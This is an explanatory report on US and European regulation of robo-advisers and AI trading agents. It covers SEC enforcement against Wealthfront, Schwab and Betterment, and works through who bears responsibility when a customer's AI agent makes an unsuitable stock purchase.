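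MiFID II's suitability duty is binding, but national regulators decide how strictly to hold firms to the points in ESMA's non-binding briefing. A firm that fully addressed all of these points would probably offer far fewer leaders, each with a long record and tight limits. Copy trading would then be safer and easier to classify, but much more like hiring an ordinary fund manager.

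## Fiduciary duty applied to robo-advisers

In the US, the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 imposes a fiduciary duty on firms paid to manage or advise on investments, including robo-advisers. The duty includes suitability but is wider. The Act doesn't spell it out, so the courts and the SEC have defined most of it.

### A newsletter that traded ahead of its readers

In 1960, Capital Gains Research Bureau mailed a monthly report on shares to about 5,000 subscribers, who paid $18 a year. Six times that year, it bought a company's shares, recommended them to subscribers as a long-term investment, and sold its own at a profit when the price rose over the next few days. It did not tell subscribers about these trades.

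The SEC asked for a court order that would make an investment advisory firm disclose its trades in shares it recommended to subscribers. Two lower courts refused because the SEC hadn't shown that the firm meant to hurt its subscribers or that they had lost money. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed them in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Capital Gains Research Bureau, Inc.* (1963). It held that Congress had wanted to expose any conflict of interest that might sway an adviser, even unconsciously, so the SEC didn't have to prove intent or loss. The firm may honestly have believed in the shares, but subscribers needed to know about its trades to judge its advice.

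The ruling also made the duty easier to apply to software, because software has no intent that a regulator could prove. In its later cases against the robo-advisers Wealthfront and Betterment, the SEC had to show only that each firm had been negligent.

### Care, loyalty and monitoring

The SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019) is the fullest official account of fiduciary duty. It divides the duty into care and loyalty, and quotes the law professor Arthur Laby that a fiduciary must "adopt the principal's goals, objectives, or ends".

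The duty of care includes suitability. An adviser must reasonably inquire into a retail client's finances, experience and goals, and must generally keep that information up to date. If the adviser chooses the broker, it must also seek the best overall terms for the client's trades.

The duty of care includes monitoring, to an extent that depends on the arrangement. An adviser who writes one financial plan for a single fee probably has no duty to review it later, while one who charges a yearly percentage of the portfolio has a fairly extensive duty to monitor it. The adviser and client can agree on quarterly reviews, for example, but the adviser must explain this clearly and get the client's informed consent. Monitoring is the most useful part of the duty for a client who has stopped logging in, because the firm must still review the account.

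Under the duty of loyalty, an adviser must not put its own interests ahead of the client's. It must either eliminate each conflict of interest or disclose it fully enough for the client to consent. Even if the client consents, the advice must be in the client's best interest. This requirement matters because the SEC generally judges consent objectively and allows firms to infer it, so a client could count as consenting to a conflict described in a document they had only skimmed.

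A contract can narrow the service but can't remove the firm's fiduciary duty. A firm may agree to manage only a client's bonds, but it may not have the client agree that it isn't a fiduciary or accept all its conflicts in advance, however sophisticated the client is. The SEC also sees few if any circumstances in which a retail contract could properly disclaim liability that clients can't legally waive, since the clause might mislead them into not using their rights.

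### Fitting the duty to software

On 23 February 2017, SEC staff published guidance on how robo-advisers could meet these obligations. It covers disclosure, questionnaires and compliance, mostly as suggestions. The law firm Morgan Lewis reprinted the guidance in *Investment Adviser Perspectives* (2017).

The staff wanted firms to tell clients that an algorithm manages the account, what assumptions it is based on, when the firm might override it, and how involved people are. In one of the staff's examples, employees oversee the algorithm but may not monitor each client's account, and a client who expected someone to review their portfolio would need to know that.

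The staff suggested that a questionnaire, besides asking for enough information, could flag contradictory answers. Someone who says they can't afford any loss and then asks for the fastest possible growth has probably misunderstood a question. But such prompts can steer people's answers, as ASIC alleges eToro's did. A fair system would flag a contradiction whether or not correcting it helped the firm make a sale.

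The staff suggested that, as part of their compliance programs, firms test their code before and after launch, check that it performs as they have described, and tell clients about changes that could materially affect their portfolios. At the time, Wealthfront's code had already failed to perform as described, and Betterment's was failing to do so.

### Wealthfront and the wash sales

Both cases concern *tax-loss harvesting*. Suppose a client buys a fund for $10,000 and it falls to $9,000. The software sells it and buys a similar fund, and the client can set the $1,000 loss against taxable gains. At a tax rate of 20%, that saves $200 this year, although the client may owe more tax later if the new fund rises. If the client buys the original fund or a substantially identical one within 30 days of the sale, the trade is a *wash sale* and the client can't use the loss that year.

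From October 2012 to mid-May 2016, Wealthfront told clients in a paper on its website that it monitored all their accounts to avoid wash sales. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Wealthfront Advisers, LLC* (2018), it did not do this monitoring. Both the software's rebalancing and a client's own instructions could cause a wash sale. Wash sales occurred in at least 31% of the accounts in the tax-loss harvesting programme.

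The sums were much smaller than that figure suggests. Between 2014 and 2016, wash sales made up about 2.3% of the losses harvested. A typical client with $5,000 of harvested losses would have had about $115 in wash sales, worth $23 in tax at 20%, and could have used much of that in a later year.

Wealthfront paid a $250,000 penalty, which also covered unrelated violations such as paying bloggers for referrals without the required disclosures. The money went to the US Treasury. The SEC did not order Wealthfront to repay clients, but did require it to send each of them a copy of the order. This was one of the SEC's first enforcement actions against robo-advisers. The SEC does not explain in the order how the false statement was discovered.

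A client could have found a wash sale by searching the account's history for a fund sold at a loss and bought again within 30 days. But Wealthfront had promised to do this check, so a client who believed the promise had little reason to check too.

### Schwab and the cost of cash

Charles Schwab launched its robo-adviser, Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, in March 2015 and advertised it as having no advisory or hidden fees. The portfolios held part of each client's money in cash. Schwab's bank lent that cash and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients.

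The SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022) reports that Schwab's internal analyses had shown that clients would make less money under most market conditions because of the cash in their portfolios. Schwab did not disclose this between March 2015 and November 2018. The cash was part of the portfolios' design, so the problem affected clients generally.

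Compared with investing everything, the yearly cost of holding cash is:

cost = share held in cash × (return on other investments − interest on cash)

A client with $50,000 might hold 10% of it in cash earning 0.5%. If the other investments return 6%, holding the cash costs the client $275 that year. That is 0.55% of the portfolio, compared with the fee of at most 0.30% that Vanguard's robo-adviser charged. But if the other investments lose 10%, holding the cash saves the client $525. Some cash can therefore be sensible, and a client couldn't judge from a single year's results whether Schwab had chosen the right amount.

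Clients could see the cash in their accounts but not Schwab's analyses, and the cost never appeared as a charge, so logging in more often would not have helped much. Some clients brought a class action alleging that Schwab had breached its fiduciary duty by keeping too much of their money in cash, but a federal judge in California dismissed it on 7 June 2022 (ThinkAdvisor, 2022).

Six days later, the SEC announced that Schwab would pay $187 million to harmed clients. The SEC based its case on what Schwab had told clients about the cash, not on a finding that a robo-adviser may never hold so much. It isn't clear whether a client, an employee or an examiner first raised the problem. In *Schwab Statement on Settlement With SEC Related to 2015-2018 Disclosures*, Charles Schwab (2022) neither admitted nor denied the allegations and pointed out that the SEC had acknowledged that the company addressed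 these matters years earlier.

### Betterment's three faults

Betterment told clients that its software checked their accounts for tax losses every day. In January 2016 it began checking each account every other trading day because of constraints on the volume of clients' trades. It didn't study how the change would affect clients or tell them about it. The SEC's *In the Matter of Betterment LLC* (2023) describes this and two other faults in the same service.

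| Fault | Period | Clients or accounts that lost out | Tax benefits lost | Average |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Checked accounts every other day | January 2016 to April 2019 | about 25,000 | $1.9 million | $76 |
| Did not disclose limits on harvesting for clients who combined Betterment's portfolio with an outside manager's | September 2017 to January 2019 | at least 3,200 | $1.0 million | $310 |
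| Coding errors switched harvesting off | November 2015 to January 2019 | at least 700 | $1.1 million | $1,570 |

Clients would have found it almost impossible to notice the change to checking every other day. If a fund dipped for one trading day, the software had an even chance of skipping the account that day, but it would always check during a dip that lasted two. To find the few harvests it missed, a client would have had to compare each fund's daily price with what they had paid and know what size of loss the software looked for. Each time the software harvested a loss, Betterment sent an email saying that the service worked "every day".

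The coding errors were easier to spot, because clients had turned on a service that then did nothing. But an account with no harvests looks the same as one whose funds have only gone up. One error affected more than 600 joint trust accounts for about 31 months before a client's inquiry alerted Betterment in June 2018. That is one successful inquiry in roughly 18,600 account-months. The true rate of inquiry may have been higher, since some accounts probably opened partway through and Betterment may have dismissed earlier questions. The other error affected at least 150 accounts for nearly three years, until an outside investment adviser that used Betterment for its own clients asked about them.

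When thousands of accounts run on the same software, one alert client can protect all the others if the firm follows up. Betterment followed up only in part. It fixed the trust-account error soon after the inquiry but didn't tell other affected clients, because it wrongly concluded that the error hadn't hurt them. After the outside adviser's inquiry, it credited some clients for 2018 but not for the two previous years. It also credited that adviser's clients, but not others in the same position, with about $9,000 for harvests lost to the undisclosed limits.

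Betterment deliberately switched from daily checks to checks every other day, but the engineers who changed the software had no reliable way to alert the employees who reviewed what the company told clients. Betterment adopted a policy to address this in July 2017, yet the references to daily checks remained until 2019.

Until 2023, Betterment's contract let the firm change the terms without notice, and clients were supposed to check the website from time to time for changes. In July 2018 the firm used this power to add that it did not guarantee how often it would harvest losses. The SEC found that Betterment breached its fiduciary duty by making material changes without notice.

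Betterment agreed to pay $9 million into a fund for affected clients, more than twice their estimated $4 million loss, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. Clients can recover their losses plus reasonable interest, and any remaining money goes to the Treasury. The SEC also allowed a minimum size for payments, so some clients with the smallest losses may get nothing.

### Can an automated adviser be a fiduciary?

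The SEC's 2019 interpretation applies the same fiduciary duty to SEC-registered robo-advisers as to other registered advisers. There is still disagreement about whether a service with no human adviser can meet this duty. In a 2016 policy statement, Massachusetts' securities regulator suggested that fully automated advisers might be inherently unable to do so.

The doubters can build on Laby's idea that a fiduciary adopts the client's ends. A program works towards whatever its designers specified, using answers to the questions they thought to include. If a client mentions to a human adviser that her husband is ill, the adviser can ask whether she will need money soon. A questionnaire with no question about illness would miss this. On this view, care includes noticing when the usual rules don't suit the client, which a program can fail to do even when it follows its rules perfectly.

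Defenders of robo-advisers reply that the duty belongs to the firm, and the program is only its tool. A company has no feelings of loyalty either, but the law has long treated companies as fiduciaries and judged them by what they do. Congress was also worried about biases that human advisers might not notice in themselves. An examiner can rerun a program on thousands of past cases to see whether it favours the firm's own funds, which is impossible with a human adviser's meetings. And because the duty depends on the agreed scope of the service, a firm can offer simple, cheap management to people who cannot afford a human adviser, as long as it is honest about what it leaves out.

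Much of the dispute is about how hard an adviser must try to learn what the client hasn't mentioned. Under the SEC's interpretation, whether an adviser must update a client's profile depends partly on whether it knows of a change such as retirement or divorce. A human adviser who hears that a client has retired may therefore have to revisit the plan, while a robo-adviser that never asks may not. This could reward firms for knowing less about their clients, but regulators could fix that by expecting automated services to ask regularly, which software can do more reliably than a busy person.

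The defenders have the better legal argument, but the doubters have identified a real weakness in the service. The three enforcement cases don't settle the matter, because all of them involved misleading statements by the firm and none was about whether software had failed to assess a client properly. The SEC can prove that a statement on a website was false far more easily than it can find a client whose portfolio is wrong because nobody asked the right question.

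### What the duty adds

Under fiduciary duty, a firm is responsible to the client for the software it uses, whoever wrote the code. The firm must also keep records, although Betterment's were too poor to show which clients had turned on tax-loss harvesting between March 2016 and October 2017. The SEC can demand documents that clients never see. This was decisive in Schwab's case, because clients could not have discovered the internal analyses by watching their accounts.

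Repayment was uneven and slow.

| Firm | Fault began | Fault ended | SEC order | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthfront | October 2012 | May 2016 | December 2018 | $250,000 to the Treasury |
| Schwab | March 2015 | November 2018 | June 2022 | $187 million to clients |
| Betterment | November 2015 | April 2019 | April 2023 | $9 million fund for clients |

In each case, the SEC issued its order more than six years after the fault began. A client could have joined, lost money and left long before then. The duty may also have prevented other faults by making firms more careful, but counting enforcement cases would not reveal them.

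Betterment fixed each coding error soon after someone asked about it, more than four years before the SEC's order, so client inquiries are still useful. A delay that long matters less for small losses that a firm can calculate and repay later than for a mistake that costs a client their house deposit.

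## Whether these rules reach a customer's own AI agent

The SEC could act against Wealthfront, Schwab and Betterment because each had taken on an adviser's duties to its clients. When customers connect their own AI agent to a brokerage account, it isn't clear that anyone takes on those duties. On 23 June 2026, a group of Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent 13 questions about such agents to Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, and asked for answers by 31 July.

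### The letter and the replies so far

The letter, published by the Office of Rep. Bill Foster (2026), mostly concerns the duties owed to customers. Its signers asked whether a broker's duties shrink when the customer picks an outside agent, when an agent's developer must register as a broker or adviser, and whether whoever controls the agent must act in the user's best interest. They also asked whether the SEC had required or recommended safeguards such as funding limits, trade approvals and transaction logs, and whether it needs new powers from Congress.

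According to the elmerdata.ai blog post *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (2026), the SEC had published no reply by 13 August. None seems to have become public since, though the SEC may have replied privately. The signers belong to the minority party and can't compel an answer.

Atkins had already partly answered this in a speech that spring, *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*. He said that firms "remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy" and that the SEC would not dictate which models they use. As elmerdata.ai points out, this settles the case of a broker that builds its own agent. But if a customer connects another company's agent to the broker's system, it is hard to say who deployed the agent. The SEC also scheduled a roundtable for 9 November on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's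 name for AI. Alois (2026), in *SEC And AI*, describes its programme as covering how firms use the technology, its risks and costs, and how the SEC could support it.

FINRA has said more, but mainly to brokers about their own use of agents. *GenAI*, part of FINRA's 2026 oversight report, warns that agents' reasoning can be hard to trace and suggests that firms consider where a person should review an agent's work. Ruppert noted that his January post on agents created no new requirements.

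FINRA released its report for 2027 on 7 December. Almazora (2026) reports in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* that the suggested safeguards include detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to trading, payment or account-modification systems. A broker could follow that advice with its own agents while inviting customers' agents to place trades. This approach has some logic, since a broker's agent might reach every customer's account and a customer's agent only one, but it does little to reassure that customer.

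Regulators abroad have not settled the question either. In January, when the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published its *Review into the long-term impact of AI on retail financial services* (2026), it planned no extra AI regulations. The resulting report, *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), found that general-purpose AI could shape people's financial decisions without clearly carrying out an activity that requires FCA authorisation. The FCA is to review that boundary within three to six months of the July report, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026). In the EU, ESMA issued a briefing in February on AI-based algorithmic trading, but *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent* (Adoni, 2026) reports that neither ESMA nor the AI Act deals clearly with agents like these.

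### If a robo-adviser chose the stock

Suppose a 70-year-old retiree puts $10,000, a quarter of her savings, into a separate account and asks for steady growth. Her delegate spends all of it on shares in one small biotech company. The shares fall by 40% before she checks the account, and she loses $4,000. The legal result depends largely on what kind of delegate she used.

A robo-adviser is the easiest case because it plainly meets the legal definition of an investment adviser. Debevoise's *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025) explains that the Investment Advisers Act defines an investment adviser as a person or firm in the business of advising others about securities for compensation. The firm recommended the shares and had discretion to buy them, and SEC rules require it to keep records of its advice and trades. It would have to explain how a single volatile stock suited a retired woman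 who wanted steady growth, and it probably could not.

The firm wouldn't necessarily owe her the full $4,000, because a suitable portfolio might have lost money too. If such a portfolio would have fallen by 5%, then:

loss caused by the breach = actual loss − loss in a suitable portfolio = $4,000 − $500 = $3,500

Collecting the money could be difficult. In 1979 the Supreme Court held that clients generally can't sue for damages under the Advisers Act, so she would have to rely on her contract, state law or arbitration, or wait for the SEC to act. Someone would still be legally responsible, and the SEC could pursue the firm even if she never opened the account.

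### If the broker's own agent chose it

Now suppose the retiree used an agent inside her broker's app, with approvals switched on. The agent proposed the purchase and she tapped yes.

Regulation Best Interest applies when a broker makes a recommendation. Whether a message counts as one depends on the circumstances, including how closely it is tailored to the customer and whether she could reasonably take it as a call to act. If software in the broker's app writes "Buy $10,000 of this company's shares" for her, that looks very much like a recommendation. The broker could reply that she wrote the instructions and the agent only carried them out, which would be a good answer if she had named the company but a poor one if she had asked for steady growth and the software picked a biotech stock.

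If the broker did recommend the shares, it needed a reasonable basis for believing they were in her best interest, given their risks and costs, her circumstances and the available alternatives. Debevoise argues that a broker that relied on a generic AI answer without considering the particular customer would probably violate this duty. Her approval wouldn't excuse the broker, because the regulation exists to protect customers who accept recommendations.

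The broker's position might be worse with approvals switched off. FINRA's Rule 3260 covers accounts over which a broker or its employees have discretion. The customer must give written authority to a named individual, and the broker must accept the account in writing, promptly approve each discretionary order and review the account frequently for excessive trading. The rule was plainly written for human brokers, since a language model cannot be the named individual. If it applied, someone at the firm should have reviewed the retiree's purchase.

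Discretion could also turn the broker into an investment adviser. Brokers are exempt from the Advisers Act only if their advice is "solely incidental" to their brokerage business and they receive no special compensation for it. The SEC said in 2019 that unlimited discretion over an account goes beyond incidental advice, although temporary or limited discretion may not. By that reasoning, switching approvals off could give the broker a fiduciary duty just as the customer stops checking each trade. That would be a sensible result, but a court might not accept it, particularly for an account that holds only $10,000.

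Terms like Robinhood's make the customer responsible for an agent's trades, but the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 voids agreements in which a customer waives a broker's duty to comply with the Act. A broker can use its terms as evidence that it never made a recommendation. If it did make one, the duties that follow still apply despite the terms.

### If she brought her own agent

If the retiree connected an outside agent, her broker probably recommended nothing, so Regulation Best Interest would not apply to the choice of shares. The broker must still keep records of the order, seek good terms for it and supervise its own business, but it could otherwise treat the order much as if she had typed it herself. FINRA's rule on discretionary accounts wouldn't clearly apply either, since neither the broker nor its employees had the discretion.

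Lawyers at Husch Blackwell, writing on LexBlog, identify three companies behind the agent that could count as the adviser: its developer, the platform that deploys it and the firm that licenses it to users. They expect that the SEC may have to decide case by case, through enforcement.

An AI company that charges $20 a month receives compensation, and an agent that selects a biotech stock gives advice about securities. It is less clear whether the company is in the *business* of giving such advice, since it sells a general-purpose model that other customers use to write code or plan holidays. In a February speech, Daly, who directs the SEC's investment management division, suggested letting investors put questions to AI trained on fund documents (summarised in Orrick, 2026). Mondaq's *SEC director encourages AI innovation and industry dialogue* reports that he listed adviser registration among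 the open questions, even for a model that would only explain a fund, not trade.

An AI company might also claim the Advisers Act's exclusion for publishers of genuine news and financial publications of general and regular circulation. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court applied this exclusion to investment newsletters that gave every subscriber the same impersonal advice, even though the SEC had revoked the publisher's registration as an adviser. The exclusion fits poorly when an agent reads the retiree's balances and chooses shares for her account, because the agent is giving personal advice on demand. The company would have a stronger argument that it supplies a tool, like a spreadsheet, that she used to advise herself.

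It might instead be a broker, which the 1934 Act defines as someone in the business of carrying out securities transactions for others. Debevoise thinks the definition could cover the developer or operator of a tool designed, run or sold to help people place trades. Atkins has suggested clarifying the definition for software, but he was discussing blockchain markets.

These tests probably cover a specialised trading agent more easily than a general one. A start-up might take a popular model, add a stock-picking strategy and sell the result for $30 a month. That product would closely resemble the services described in FINRA's *Know the Risks of Auto-Trading Services Offered by Unregistered Entities* (2025), which send trading instructions directly to an investor's brokerage account. Registered advisers can offer such services too, but FINRA warns that customers of unregistered providers might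 lose a lot of money before they realise any trades have happened. Yet the retiree could get the same bad trade from the start-up's agent or from the general-purpose model it is built on.

Proving what happened would also be harder. The broker has a record of the order, while the AI company may have the conversation in which she asked for steady growth. Unless that company is a registered adviser or broker, securities law doesn't clearly require it to keep the conversation. Christiana Aristidou, a lawyer interviewed by Adoni, expects that the decisive issue in a lawsuit may at first be whether anyone can reconstruct the events.

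The table shows the most likely results. Only the robo-adviser's column is reasonably settled.

| | Robo-adviser | Broker's in-app agent | Outside agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who recommended the shares? | The robo-adviser's firm | Probably the broker | Perhaps the developer or seller |
| Who had discretion? | The firm | Nobody, if she approved the trade; otherwise probably the broker | Nobody, if she approved it; otherwise the agent, with no firm clearly responsible |
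| Who must keep records? | The firm | The broker | The broker for the order; perhaps nobody for the advice |
| Who pays? | The firm, for about $3,500, if her claim succeeds | The broker, for a similar sum, if it made the recommendation or had discretion | Probably the retiree |

The customer could still sue the developer under ordinary contract or negligence law, although the developer's terms may limit what she can recover. Fraud would be hard to prove because it usually requires intent, and according to LexBlog, there may be no person who intended to deceive her. If a court found that the developer was an adviser, intent would matter less, as in the SEC's cases against Wealthfront and Betterment.

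European law on copy trading suggests a different answer, because it generally treats automatic copying as portfolio management even though the customer chose which trader to copy. A broker that automatically carries out an outside agent's trades is doing something similar. The comparison is imperfect because a copy-trading platform selects and ranks the traders available to copy, whereas the retiree found her agent elsewhere.

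### Are new duties needed?

Many people in finance think the existing rules are good enough. In March and May, firms and others met with the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a body of US financial regulators. According to FSOC's *AI Roundtable Readout* (2026) from May, they asked for rules that are technology-neutral and based on principles. A technology-neutral rule applies to what a firm does, whatever tools it uses, so regulators don't have to rewrite it for every new model. Debevoise writes that there is no "GenAI made me do it" defence.

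Atkins also points out that when electronic trading systems spread in the late 1990s, the SEC gave them several years of case-by-case relief before it wrote rules to fit them. If the SEC had written detailed rules for AI agents in May 2026, those rules might already be out of date. For example, Robinhood's agents no longer trade only shares.

This view is convincing for robo-advisers and mostly convincing for in-app agents, because a registered firm controls the delegate. It is less convincing for outside agents. The rules may be neutral about technology, but they assume that someone acts as adviser or broker. When a trade involves an AI company, a broker and a customer, each can say that someone else had that role. FSOC's *AI Roundtable Readout* (2026) records that even some participants in the March roundtable wanted regulators to update what they expect of human oversight when firms use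 agents.

Others would hold the user responsible. Sophie Gerber, who runs a regulatory reporting company, told Adoni that people who give an agent permission to trade are as responsible for its actions as for their own. After all, the retiree was free to spend $10,000 on the same biotech stock without an agent, and the separate account protected the rest of her savings.

A right to disown bad trades would also be easy to abuse. If the shares were equally likely to rise or fall by 40%, a customer who kept the gains and got the losses refunded would make $2,000 on average at the broker's expense. Brokers would soon stop accepting outside agents.

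Gerber's position seems fair when the user gave a reckless instruction or ignored a clear warning, but it is less fair when the user couldn't have known about the fault. Mills reports that about 26% of UK consumers trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, while few realise that formal routes to compensation won't apply. Users also struggle to tell good AI advice from bad. Making the retiree responsible for her agent's mistakes gives her a reason to check its work without making her any better at checking it.

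The case for new duties starts with who could have prevented the loss. Aristidou expects responsibility to follow capability, control and the ability to prevent harm. An AI company can fix a fault for every customer at once, and a broker can hold an order before it reaches the market. A fault could also spread widely. Adoni looked at ten major brokers and platforms that let customers connect agents and found that nine accept Claude.

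But if AI companies had to assess every user as a financial adviser would, they might refuse to discuss investments. That would hurt people who have no other help. Only about 9% of UK consumers use traditional financial advice, and Mills thinks AI could reach many of the rest.

The most reasonable arrangement would probably divide responsibility by the kind of fault. The user would be responsible for choosing and instructing the agent, the broker for limits that only it can enforce, and the developer for hidden incentives and for an agent that ignores a clear instruction. Under this arrangement, the retiree might still lose part of her $4,000, because "steady growth" is not a very clear instruction.

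### What the proposals still ask of the user

Each of the main proposals would affect the retiree's purchase differently. The table assumes that she kept the default settings and that any money she didn't put into the biotech stock stayed in cash.

| Proposal | Effect on the purchase | What she must notice |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of loyalty for AI developers | Prevents it only if the developer stood to gain | Nothing, if a regulator checks |
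| Default cap of 20% of the account in one stock | Cuts the loss from $4,000 to $800 | Nothing |
| Default approval of each trade | Stops it if she refuses | That the order puts all her money in one stock |
| Audit log | None at the time | The loss, and that the trade broke her instructions |
| Payment-law protection | None | Nothing she noticed would help |

**Loyalty.** In July 2023, the SEC proposed a rule against software that favours the firm using it. Brokers and advisers would have had to look for conflicts of interest in the predictive technology they use with investors, and to eliminate or neutralise the effect of any that put the firm's interests ahead of the investor's. Disclosure alone would not have been enough. Critics objected that the definition of the technology was broad enough to cover a spreadsheet. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025. In their letter, the House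 Democrats urge the agency to revisit the issues the proposal raised.

The proposal's strength was that it required nothing of the user. A customer can't see that an agent trades slightly too often because the broker earns money from each order. But the proposal covered only brokers and advisers, so it would have applied to the in-app agent and not to a general AI company. A loyalty duty for developers would fill that gap, and it may become more important if AI companies start taking payment to favour certain products, a possibility Mills raises. That duty wouldn't help the retiree if her agent had simply made a mistake, so the developer would also need a duty of care.

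A default cap on each holding would have helped the retiree most, provided the broker enforced it. The cap is crude, because it would still have let the agent buy five biotech stocks that all fell together. It would also annoy a customer who keeps most of their savings in index funds and wants to bet a small account on one company. That customer could switch the cap off, but the retiree could also do so on the agent's advice.

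Approvals depend much more on attention. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in June that human review is unrealistic at the speed of agentic trading, according to Adoni. The Bank is considering kill switches and circuit breakers, which stop trading when something goes wrong. Breeden is surely right about an agent that trades all day. But the retiree's agent placed one order, for a long-term investment in a single company, and it could have waited until the retiree had read the details.

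A broker could combine the two safeguards by asking for approval only when an order would exceed the cap. The customer would then see few prompts, each for an unusual trade. A prompt that read "This order puts 100% of your account in one company" would be much more informative than one that gave the company's name and the number of shares.

Aristidou proposes that logs record the user's original instructions, the data the agent received, the version of the agent that acted, and any warnings or blocks. With such a log, the retiree could show that she had asked for steady growth. But she would first have to notice the loss and complain, and by then the money would be gone.

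Logs are more useful if somebody else reads them too. Debevoise suggests that firms using AI watch for unusual patterns across clients, such as a sudden rise in purchases of shares in small technology companies. Brokers could monitor customers' agents in the same way. One retiree buying a biotech stock looks normal, but 3,000 agents buying it within an hour would be worth investigating, and the broker could pause their orders without waiting for a complaint.

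US law strongly protects people against unauthorised payments, so it may seem a natural model for AI agents. Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, someone whose debit card is stolen generally loses no more than $50 if they report it within two business days of learning of the theft. After that, the limit rises to $500. If they don't report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of receiving the statement that shows it, they may bear all later losses that prompt reporting would have prevented. Credit card holders are liable for at most $50 of unauthorised charges.

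The retiree couldn't use these rules because the 1978 Act doesn't cover transfers made mainly to buy securities through a regulated broker. Even where the Act applies, an agent's mistake usually wouldn't count as unauthorised. If a customer gives a debit card to a friend who spends more than agreed, the customer is liable until they tell the bank that the friend no longer has permission. A bank could argue that the same applies to an agent. Credit card law also depends on whether whoever used the card had authority, so an agent that buys the wrong trainers has probably not made an unauthorised purchase.

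The rules are more likely to protect a customer if a criminal takes over the agent and uses it to send money out of a bank account. But the bank might argue that the customer gave the agent access, and the customer would still have to spot the payment in time. Such cases could become common, since FINRA reports that criminal takeovers of brokerage accounts have increased notably over the past year.

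Mills points out that existing payment frameworks assume a person approves each payment, and describes a system in which users give agents limited authority that they can withdraw. Lawmakers could then treat any payment beyond that authority as unauthorised. If a user had allowed an agent to spend up to $50 on groceries, a $290 pair of trainers would break the limit, and the card company could decline the payment automatically without the user having to notice it.

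That would be harder for investments, because software can check "$50 on groceries" far more easily than "steady growth". The retiree would have had to turn her aim into a rule, such as no more than 20% in any one company. People who know to set such a rule are probably not the ones who most need it, so brokers have a good reason to set one by default.
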